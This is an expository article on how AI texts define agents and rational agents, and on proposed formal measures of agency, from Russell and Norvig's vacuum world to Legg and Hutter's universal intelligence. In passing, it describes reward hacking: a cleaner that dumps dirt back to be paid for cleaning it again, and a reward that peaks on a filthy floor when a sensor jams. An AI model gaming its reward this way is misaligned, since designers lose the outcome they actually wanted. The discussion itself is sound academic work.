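# Formal measures of agency in artificial agents and the textbook definition of a rational agent

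## The agent and the rational agent in standard AI texts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and a rational agent is one that chooses the actions it can expect to produce the best results by a stated standard. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* around these two ideas in 1995 and have kept them at its centre through the fourth edition of 2020. Courses still start with these ideas. For example, the University of Basel lecture slides *Rational Agents* (Helmert, 2026) introduce the field through an agent, an environment and a performance measure. Researchers who want to know whether a system pursues goals, or how strongly, start from the same vocabulary, even if only to criticise it, and some have proposed formal measures of agency to supplement it.

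### Russell and Norvig's definitions

Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through actuators (fourth edition, quoted in the study notes *Intelligent Agents*). A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands and voice. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. Software receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by writing files and sending packets. The environment could in principle be the whole universe. In practice, according to the reader's notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, it is the part whose state the designer cares about, which affects what the agent perceives and is affected by the agent's actions. Whoever describes the system decides where to draw the line between agent and environment.

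A percept is what the agent's sensors pick up at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything the agent has ever perceived. The agent's choice of action can depend only on its built-in knowledge and the percept sequence so far. The agent function is the rule that assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. In the university course page *Environments & Agents*, Weeger writes it as f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions. In research papers, the usual terms are "observation" for percept and "policy" for agent function. The agent program is the code that computes the function on a physical machine.

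In principle, anyone could recover the agent function by giving the agent every percept sequence and recording what it does, but this would not reveal the agent's program. Russell and Norvig (1995) illustrate the difference with a calculator's square-root key in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of their textbook. The function is an enormous table of numbers and their roots, while a program of a few lines can compute the same roots using Newton's method. For chess, they estimate that the table would have about 35^100 entries. A lookup table and a search procedure could therefore have the same agent function, in which case they would be equally rational, because the definition of rationality depends only on which action follows which percepts.

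That definition needs a standard of success. A performance measure provides one by assigning a score to any sequence of environment states. The score does not depend on the agent's opinion of its own performance, because an agent that graded itself could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. A rational agent responds to each possible percept sequence with an action that maximises the expected value of the performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge. In symbols, after percept sequence p it picks an action a that maximises E[M | p, a, K], where M is the performance measure, K is the built-in knowledge, and E is the average over everything that p and K leave uncertain, assuming the agent goes on choosing well afterwards. Whether an agent counts as rational therefore depends on the performance measure, its prior knowledge, the available actions and the percept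 sequence, and a change in any of them can reverse the judgement.

The core sentence has hardly changed since 1995, when the first edition called actuators "effectors" and the agent function a "mapping", and defined an "ideal rational agent". The bigger change is in who sets the performance measure. In the first edition, Russell and Norvig insist on "an objective performance measure imposed by some authority", by which they mean outside observers. In the fourth, as *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* records, the measure comes from the designer, because machines have no preferences of their own, and the machine may or may not contain an explicit copy of it. The fourth edition also allows for a measure that nobody knows, since the designer may be unsure how to write it down or may not know who the eventual user is. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig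 call the task of matching the machine's objective to people's true preferences the value alignment problem. They add that a wrong objective can be fixed in the laboratory by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again, but that this stops being viable once capable systems are out in the world.

### The two-square vacuum cleaner

The third edition's version of the chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, works through a toy world whose floor has two squares, A on the left and B on the right. A cleaning machine senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. Its policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

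Russell and Norvig say that whether this policy is rational depends on the assumptions, and they claim that it is rational under the following ones. The performance measure gives one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. The machine is given the layout of the floor, but not the location of the dirt or its own starting square. Clean squares stay clean, sucking always works, and the sensors are accurate. Russell and Norvig leave the proof as an exercise.

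If both squares start clean, the machine scores 2 points after every action, for a total of 2,000, the maximum. If only its own square is dirty, the first action cleans it and the total is again 2,000. If only the other square is dirty, the machine must first move there, which loses one point and leaves 1,999. If both are dirty, it sucks, moves and sucks again. The first two of those actions score only 1 point each, so the total is 1,998. No policy could score higher in any of the four cases, even if the machine were told where the dirt was. The policy therefore maximises the expected score whatever probabilities the machine assigns to the four cases.

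If each move now incurs a one-point penalty, the same policy keeps losing points after the floor is clean because the machine continues to move back and forth. According to *Intelligent Agents*, a better agent does nothing once it is sure that all the squares are clean. The table gives the totals.

| Floor at the start | Original policy, moves free | Original policy, moves cost 1 | Check the other square once, then stop, moves cost 1 | Best possible with full knowledge, moves cost 1 |
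|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both squares clean | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| Only the machine's square dirty | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| Only the other square dirty | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Both squares dirty | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 | 1,997 |

The original policy loses about half its score because the designer changed the scoring, while the machine and the floor stayed the same. The stopping policy is rational under both measures, since it earns the same score as the original when moves are free. Other assumptions also affect which policy is rational. If clean squares can get dirty again, the machine should recheck them occasionally, and if it does not know the layout, it should explore.

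Stopping also requires memory. When the machine is on a clean square A, it should move if it has not yet visited B and stay if it has, so the same observation can require different actions. If the machine may start on either square, a policy that uses only the current observation cannot reliably make it visit the other square and then stop. This is why the definition refers to whole percept sequences.

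Scoring an agent is harder than it looks. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, a rational machine can raise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back on it and cleaning it again. In a footnote in their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig imagine an agent that brings in new dirt each morning. They advise designers to reward what they want in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than how they think the agent should behave.

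### Rationality without omniscience

The last two columns of the table differ by a point when the other square is clean, because the stopping policy makes a trip that a machine with full knowledge would skip. The trip can still be rational. Suppose the machine starts on a clean square and gives probability p to the other being dirty. Compared with staying put, going to look gains 998 points if the other square is dirty and loses 1 if it is clean. Going is better on average when 998p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/999. At even odds, the rational machine therefore goes, even though it loses a point half the time.

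Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance. In their example, a man crosses an empty Paris street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner overhead. He was not irrational to cross. They remark that an agent with a radar for falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational. They settle on expected performance because no one can design a system that always does what later turns out to have been best. Even a perfectly rational poker player loses some hands, as Weeger points out, and Minesweeper sometimes requires a guess between two squares that are equally likely to hide a mine.

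An agent that lacks information can still be irrational. One that steps into a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though it has no percept of the approaching truck. Crossing without information is risky, and looking first was an available action with a higher expected score. Russell and Norvig call this information gathering, which means acting to change what the agent will perceive later, and they count it as part of rationality. The cleaner's trip to the other square is a simple example.

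### What the book means by autonomy

Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. Most people instead call a machine autonomous when it runs without anyone at the controls. David Poole and Alan Mackworth use the word this way in the section *Agents Situated in Environments* of their textbook, also a standard text.

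Russell and Norvig imagine a clockmaker who knew that a clock's owner would fly to Australia on a certain day and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the right time, but they say the intelligence would seem to be the clockmaker's. In another of their examples, a dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. In a third, a female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she does not learn to skip the check even after dozens of repetitions.

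An agent needs some built-in knowledge, because without experience or help from its designer it could only act at random. But Russell and Norvig hold that a rational agent should also be autonomous, meaning that it should learn what it can to make up for prior knowledge that is partial or wrong. Their definition supports this requirement less clearly than they suggest. In the third edition's *Intelligent Agents*, they grant that an agent in a completely known environment need not perceive or learn, since it "simply acts correctly". The definition therefore requires learning only where the built-in knowledge falls short. Even then, it is hard to apply to the dung beetle. If the beetle has a built-in assumption that the ball never goes missing, miming the plug is the best action on that assumption, and it is unclear from the definition whether a false assumption counts as knowledge.

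### A tool for analysing systems

Russell and Norvig define an agent very broadly. In the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* (p. 36), just before turning to rationality, they write that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that would divide the world into agents and non-agents. For example, one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percept sequence "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They add that all engineering produces artefacts that interact with the world, and that AI works at the end of the spectrum where the artefacts have substantial computing resources and the task requires nontrivial decisions. Weeger quotes the same passage from a 2022 printing.

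The disclaimer dates to the 1995 first edition, where the example was a clock. A clock has no percepts, and its only right action is to move its hands. Russell and Norvig say it still acts rationally if it fails to adjust when its owner flies from California to Australia, because it cannot perceive the move. The calculator also appears in that edition, but there its square-root key is an example of a "very simple agent". Poole and Mackworth apply the term just as broadly in *Agents and Environments*, where their examples of agents include a dog, a worm, a lamp and a corporation.

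On this view, calling something an agent is a choice of method, judged by whether the description is useful. That is reasonable for a textbook whose readers want to build things, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a finished system pursues goals. Critics have gone further and argued that every system fits the definition.

### The reinforcement learning version

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its account of agent and environment has the same structure but is more mathematical. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) state a general form of this account for a system that learns to operate smartphone apps.

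The interface between agent and environment consists of a finite set of actions A and a finite set of observations O, each with at least two members. A history is the alternating record of observations and actions so far, h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t). The agent is a policy, a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. The environment is a function from a history and an action to a probability distribution over the next observation. A reward function r assigns a number to each history and action, and the agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r_t]. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

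Much of this restates Russell and Norvig in different notation, though the history includes the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, and the policy may randomise. The requirement of at least two observations excludes Russell and Norvig's 1995 example of a clock, but admits a machine that receives observations and ignores them. The reward differs more seriously from the textbook's performance measure, because it depends only on what the agent has observed and done, while the performance measure evaluates what happens in the environment. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor jams on "clean". A reward that counts "clean" readings would then be at its maximum on a filthy floor, while Russell and Norvig's measure would be zero. Beechey and colleagues also make no assumption about where the reward comes from and allow the agent to generate it internally, so the outside judge that the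 textbook insisted on is optional.

Their phone-operating agent shows how a large language model fits the scheme. It first converts the history of screenshots, instructions and past actions into a prompt of limited length. The model then generates text, which may include reasoning. A parser extracts an executable command from that text, such as a click or a drag, and only this command counts as the action. The agent function maps histories to commands, and the agent program consists of the prompt-builder, the model and the parser.

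A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the special case in which the present observation contains everything relevant about the past. The observation is then the state s of the environment. The probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the present state and action, and so does the reward R(s, a). An agent in an MDP gains nothing from remembering how it got where it is, so its policy can be a function of the state alone. The best achievable value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation,

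V(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

and a rational action is one that attains the maximum. The vacuum world would be an MDP if the machine could see both squares. It would have eight states, two positions times four patterns of dirt (plus a step counter, if the lifetime ends at 1,000). With the machine's actual sensors, "on A, clean" covers two different states, one with B dirty and one with B clean, and once moves cost a point the right action differs between them. Such an environment is partially observable, and there the policy has to use the history.

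### Acting as if one maximised expected utility

Economists and philosophers reach the same idea by studying choice. A utility function U assigns numbers to outcomes, a probability function P expresses beliefs about which outcome x would follow an action a, and the expected utility of the action is Σ_x P(x | a) U(x). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944, for gambles with known odds, that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to cases without given odds, where the chooser's preferences reveal both the utilities and the beliefs. Both results are stated in terms of "as if" because neither theorem describes what goes on inside the chooser. The vacuum cleaner, for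 example, contains one conditional rule and no utilities, yet under the first scoring scheme it acts exactly as a maximiser of expected clean squares would. Russell and Norvig call agents that do contain a utility function and compute with it utility-based agents, and describe the function, in the wording that *Intelligent Agents* reproduces, as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximises its internal utility function perfectly is rational by its designer's performance measure if the two agree, but can be irrational by that measure if they differ.

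### Agency, rationality and capability

The definitions distinguish whether a system is an agent, whether it is rational, and how capable it is, three questions that people tend to merge when they talk about AI. A system is an agent if someone can usefully describe it as receiving observations and acting on an environment. It is rational if its actions are the best available under a given performance measure, based on what it has observed and what it knew beforehand. Its capability is how well it performs and in how wide a range of environments, which depends heavily on its sensors, actuators and knowledge.

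The answers can come apart in every direction. The clock is a rational agent with next to no capability. In an environment with a single state, where every action earns the same reward, every agent is rational, as Weeger observes, and that includes one that tosses coins. A strong chess program has the opposite profile. It can beat any human player, but since exhaustive calculation of the best move is out of reach, it will presumably sometimes choose a worse one, and by the strict definition it is then not rational. (Bounded optimality, a later refinement, judges a program against the best that its hardware could run.)

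*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines agency more narrowly, as "the ability to change the world to achieve goals", and separates it from intelligence. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with great skill, and calls it non-agentic. It would still be an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, because it receives questions through sensors and gives answers through actuators. That definition doesn't mention goals, which the textbook introduces only later, through a performance measure chosen by someone other than the agent.

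## What the textbook definitions leave undefined

Given a performance measure, Russell and Norvig's definition determines whether a policy is rational. The definition is harder to apply to a finished system whose goal nobody has written down. Any behaviour is rational under some performance measure, so finding one that fits the system doesn't show an observer what the system is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything.

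### Every policy is rational for some measure

The argument is short. Let f be any deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action after the same history.

1. A policy is rational under a performance measure if no other policy has a higher expected score.
2. The observer is free to choose the measure.
3. One possible measure, M_f, gives 1 to a history in which every action agrees with f, and 0 to every other history.
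4. A system that follows f scores 1 with certainty in any environment, and no policy can score more than 1.
5. So f is rational under M_f, whatever f is.

A vacuum cleaner that always tries to move right and never sucks is useless on a dirty floor by the designer's measure, but it gets full marks under the measure that rewards always moving right. The textbook's original cleaner scores 0 under that measure because it eventually sucks or moves left.

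A constant performance measure gives every history the same score, so all policies tie for best and are rational, including those that choose actions by tossing coins. Being rational for some performance measure therefore doesn't rule out any policy.

The result also holds in a Markov decision process, even though the reward there cannot depend on the history. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any such environment, there is a reward function that makes the policy optimal. If the policy is deterministic, the reward can make it the only optimal one. If the policy randomises, any reward that makes it optimal also makes every other policy that uses only the same actions optimal.

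M_f judges the whole history at once, and this detail matters a little. Suppose M_f instead gave one point for each action that agrees with f, and suppose f requires the machine to switch itself off at step 5. The machine could then score higher by departing from f at that step and collecting points for its later actions. All-or-nothing scoring prevents this because a single departure from f loses the whole score.

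The textbook definition still has content when the measure is given. The shuttling cleaner is irrational if it loses a point for each move. But "this behaviour maximises something" does not imply "this system has a goal", and people do make that inference about AI. They argue that a powerful system would avoid strategies that are sure to lose out to some alternative, so it would act as an expected-utility maximiser, and would therefore pursue goals. Rohin Shah rejects the last step in the post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Grace (2021), who disputes Shah's conclusion, illustrates the problem with a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function may return 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

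The disagreement depends on what the system has preferences over. A trader might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. This is a mistake if the trader cares about fruit and money, since the trader ends up with the same apple and three pennies fewer, but it is optimal if the trader cares about making exactly that sequence of trades. So the argument from avoidable losses works only for a system that already cares about outcomes. There may be good reasons to think a given AI system does, for instance because its developers trained it on results, but the theorem does not provide them.

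### Judging by states of the environment

Blocking the triviality argument requires restricting the choice of measure, since the other steps are routine. Russell and Norvig's advice to score the environment rather than the agent's behaviour suggests one restriction, which M_f violates because it scores the machine's actions.

The restriction matters if the measure only adds up points for each state. On a clean floor, the original cleaner moves back and forth between squares A and B forever. If one square earns more than the other, the cleaner should go there and stay. Shuttling can be rational only if the two earn the same, but then standing still is equally rational, so no measure of this type can make shuttling the single best behavior. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves more generally that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some reward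 on states only if it expresses coherent preferences over states, which not every set does.

But Russell and Norvig let the performance measure score whole sequences of states. A measure could then give 1 to any sequence in which the machine's position changes at every step, which would again make shuttling on a clean floor the only rational policy. Their advice rules out M_f as written, but it still allows a very similar measure wherever actions leave distinct traces in the environment.

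It does nothing against the constant measure, which gives 0 to every state regardless of the action. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this point to work on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a system's reward function from its behaviour. Russell discussed it in 1998, and again with Andrew Ng in 2000. Banning constant measures would not help much either. A cleaner's score could depend only on the weather outside, which varies but which the cleaner cannot affect, and every policy would again be rational. Some researchers penalise complicated goals, which counts against M_f but hardly against a reward of zero.

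An observer who knew how a system ranked all its options could test the claim that it was maximising a reward, because some rankings don't come from any reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* considers a small environment with four policies. With the order of one pair fixed, there are 12 ways to rank the four without ties, and only six of them come from a reward function. But an observer normally sees only the option the system took.

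### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, proposed that a system counts as an agent, roughly, if the "intentional stance" is useful for understanding it. This means treating the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. The test does not depend on finding a goal that fits. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett distinguishes this stance from two other ways to predict what something will do, which are to work from its material and the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what it was built to do (the design stance).

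A chess program shows why one might want to describe a machine as having goals and beliefs. Predicting its next move from the currents in its circuits is hopeless, and working through its code by hand would take far too long. A player who assumes that the program wants to win and can see an undefended queen can predict in a second that it will take the queen, and will usually be right.

A stone rolling down a hill is at the other end. Someone could say that it wants to reach the bottom or, as Abel and colleagues suggest, that it wants to convince all observers that it is a rock. Neither description helps us predict anything that we couldn't already predict from gravity and the shape of the slope. The first even leads to wrong predictions, because a stone that lands in a hollow stays there, while something that wanted to reach the bottom and could move would climb out.

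The thermostat is a less clear case. An observer who assumes that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is at 18 can correctly predict that the heating will come on, whether the device contains a bending metal strip or a chip. But an engineer who knows that it switches the heater on below the set temperature can predict the same thing without mentioning beliefs. The usefulness of the intentional stance therefore depends partly on what the observer already knows.

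Suppose the thermostat breaks and always outputs "20 degrees", whatever it senses and wherever its owner turns the dial. Abel and colleagues point out that one can still describe it as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. While the dial is at 20, it gives the same output as a working thermostat. An observer could tell the two apart only by turning the dial, so a record of ordinary behaviour may not be enough to distinguish them.

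A lookup table of a few thousand positions can play noughts and crosses without ever losing. The intentional stance predicts the table's moves exactly as well as it predicts those of a program that searches ahead. If usefulness for prediction is all that matters, the table wants to win as much as the program does. Many people find that hard to accept, because the table never compares two moves. The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar objection in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies.

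Dennett's test improves on the definition of rationality because it gives a reason to dismiss the stone's goal, which does not help predict what the stone does. But the test provides no numerical measure of predictive benefit and no rule for how much is enough.

### Four conditions for agency

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde took a more demanding approach in 2009, in a paper called *Defining Agency*. They list conditions that a system has to meet and deny agency to any system that misses one. They treat goals and adaptation together, while Abel and colleagues separate them, which gives four conditions:

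- **Individuality.** A boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- **Source of action.** The system produces its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not meet this condition, and a bird flapping its wings does.
- **Normativity.** The system has goals or norms that regulate how it deals with its environment.
- **Adaptivity.** The system changes its outputs in response to its inputs, in ways that serve those goals.

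The separation lets us grant, for the sake of argument, that the broken thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees and still deny it agency, because nothing it senses affects its output. The stone fails an earlier condition, because gravity moves it. A working thermostat arguably passes, although someone could object that the air in the room pushes the metal strip much as the wrecking ball pushes the wall. The game-playing table also passes, if winning counts as its goal, because its replies depend on what the opponent does. The four conditions don't require a system to look ahead or hold beliefs.

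Whether the textbook's cleaner is adaptive depends on what "adaptive" means. The cleaner responds to dirt, so its output changes with its input, but its rule never changes. If "adaptive" means that experience alters the rule, the cleaner is not adaptive. Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer who worked on control systems, wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the question is what it adapts to. Abel and colleagues argue that all four conditions depend on such choices by the observer, which they call a reference frame.

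It also matters whose goal an agent pursues, and definitions in computer science disagree about this. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven of them. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge wrote in 1999 that agents act to "meet their design objectives". In law, as *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) points out, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is an agent under Wooldridge's definition, but the preference for 20 degrees belongs to the person who set it.

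The table lists what someone would have to add to the textbook definitions before they could decide such cases.

| Gap | What the definitions leave open | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which parts belong to the system and which to its environment | A phone-operating agent could be the language model alone, or the model with its prompt-builder and parser |
| Source of action | Whether the system produces its outputs or something outside forces them | A wall "acts" by falling over |
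| Ownership of the goal | Whether the performance measure expresses a goal of the system, its designer or its user | A thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its owner likes |
| Adaptation | Whether outputs have to depend on inputs, and whether the rule itself has to change | A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees is rational under a measure that rewards that output |
| Internal beliefs | Whether the system has to represent its environment or its goal | A table and a search program make identical moves |
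| Degree | How much of an agent a system is | A calculator and a chess program both qualify |

### Which language-model systems count as agents

These gaps have become a practical nuisance since companies began selling software built on large language models as "agents". People do not even agree on what the textbook's definition is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote the 1995 sentence about sensors and effectors, which a calculator satisfies. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, attributes to the same book a much longer definition, which a calculator does not satisfy. It says that an agent operates autonomously, perceives its environment, persists over a long period, adapts to change, and creates and pursues goals.

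Benthall and Clark, who work at the AI governance company Monitaur, argue that even the goal-seeking sense of the word is less precise than it looks. They observe that there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation, which is the triviality argument in the language of reinforcement learning. Developers train chatbots on people's approval and disapproval of their answers, so in a sense a chatbot maximises approval, and Benthall and Clark conclude that chatbots are already agents by the classic definition. They propose using "agentic AI" for a way of delivering software that carries out multi-step work inside businesses, and accept that this excludes a robot that explores the deep sea on its own. Their definition may describe the market well, but it doesn't help determine whether a system has goals.

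Bent instead requires an agent to make a measurable and lasting difference to its environment, pursue objectives through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Simple chatbots, classifiers and static expert systems (programs that apply a fixed set of rules written by specialists) do not qualify. Language models with access to tools are borderline, and whether they qualify depends on how the particular system is built. The two-square cleaner, the textbook's standard example of a rational agent, does not qualify either, because it has no memory and does not plan.

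Bent then rates each system that passes as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. An ordinary robot vacuum gets a threshold rating for interaction and goals, and an intermediate rating for temporal coherence and autonomy. It is weakest on learning, because it does not improve with experience. Bent excludes expert systems partly because they cannot learn, which is hard to reconcile with including the vacuum, since the vacuum cannot learn either and learning is not one of the three entry requirements.

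Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or reached only through people. Goal complexity runs from no goal to goals the system generates for itself. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle. They score four systems that existed by 2024.

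| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 comes out above AlphaGo on goal complexity, even though AlphaGo plans many moves ahead towards a definite result. On Bent's account, a simple chatbot merely reacts and has no goal-directed behaviour to rate. The two frameworks appeared in the same year and draw on much of the same literature, yet they disagree about whether such a system belongs on the scale at all. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do hedge by calling their four examples agents or "proto-agents".)

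The scores also depend heavily on how the assessor describes a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the outcome of a game, within fixed rules. But they also say it has complete mastery of that small world, and a system with comprehensive control of a simulated environment would get 3 on their grid. A system with no goal scores 0 on the goal scale and is not an agent, but they give no procedure for establishing that a goal is absent, so a stone would score 1 if the assessor counted rolling downhill as a goal.

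The profiles are still useful for their intended purpose. Knowing that a system acts in the physical world with little oversight helps a regulator a lot in deciding how closely to supervise it, whether or not it has goals. The profiles are less useful as evidence that a system has goals.

By September 2026, there was still no agreed definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires the language model to direct its own process and its use of tools. A program that files expense claims overnight by following fixed steps, with a language model reading the receipts, would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The confusion also affects users. In one study that Lassiter and Bent describe, people hesitated to give an agent instructions because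 they could not tell how far it would go.

Lassiter and Bent try to make Bent's five dimensions measurable by matching them to existing tests. For navigation, a standard score averages the following quantity over many trials:

S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

Here S is 1 if the system reaches the target and 0 if it does not, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path the system took. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a target 10 metres away scores 0.5. The score measures how well a system reaches a target the tester has chosen, so a ball that rolls straight down a slope to a target at the bottom would score 1.

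## Measuring how rationally an agent performs

The navigation score measures one skill on one kind of task. Other researchers have looked for scores that apply to agents more generally. They keep the textbook's agent, environment and performance measure, but ask how well an agent performs rather than whether it is rational.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of the phrase mathematically.

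The first problem is how to give an agent a goal. Legg and Hutter have the environment send a reward between 0 and 1 with each observation. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, so winning at chess and keeping a floor clean are goals set by two different environments. A built-in goal would limit each agent to one task, and a goal explained in words would work only for agents that understand language.

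An agent's success in an environment μ is its expected total reward, V(π, μ), where π is the agent's policy. Legg and Hutter keep this total finite by considering only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. A discount factor would also keep it finite, but it would impose a time horizon. With γ = 0.95, for instance, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require more.

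Legg and Hutter's "wide range" is every such environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It includes games of chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

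The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of a policy is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

In textbook terms, total reward is the performance measure and the weights are the built-in knowledge. The policy with the highest Υ is the rational one for an agent whose initial beliefs are those weights. Hutter had already defined this policy and named it AIXI. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from Υ is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter compare the situation to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Statisticians can check a sequence for many patterns,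 though not for every possible one, and a tester could likewise try an agent in a finite sample of environments.

Suppose, for example, that only two environments, A and B, count. The shortest description of A is 3 bits long and that of B is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns 1 in A and 0 in B, while a generalist earns 0.5 in each.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Υ with weights 1/8 and 1/32 | Υ with weights 1/32 and 1/8 |
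|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The specialist scores higher only if its speciality is the simpler of the two environments. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. Their reason is that chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They argue this informally and do not calculate either score.

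### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, which this theory fixes by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter hold that the choice of machine hardly matters. One machine can imitate another using a fixed translation program, so switching machines lengthens any description by at most the length of the translator, which they expect to be short for reasonable machines. But a few bits can make a large difference to the weights. In the example, changing the lengths from 3 and 5 bits to 5 and 3 reversed the ranking.

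In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. They describe an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it gets no reward. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and leaves 0.001 for all the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, every policy that starts with the action leading to heaven scores above 0.999, and every policy that starts with the other action scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

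The same construction can defeat any agent that always makes the same first move, including AIXI, since one can find out that move and choose a reference machine that sends the agent to hell for making it. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which its intelligence score is almost as high as any policy can get. This is another form of the triviality argument that every policy is rational for some performance measure.

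An agent with bad initial weights may not learn better from experience. For any computable policy, however bad, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If AIXI uses these weights as its beliefs, it sticks to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never discovers that departing would not end its rewards. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Their proof treats the weighted average of all the environments as an environment itself, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to avoid this step.

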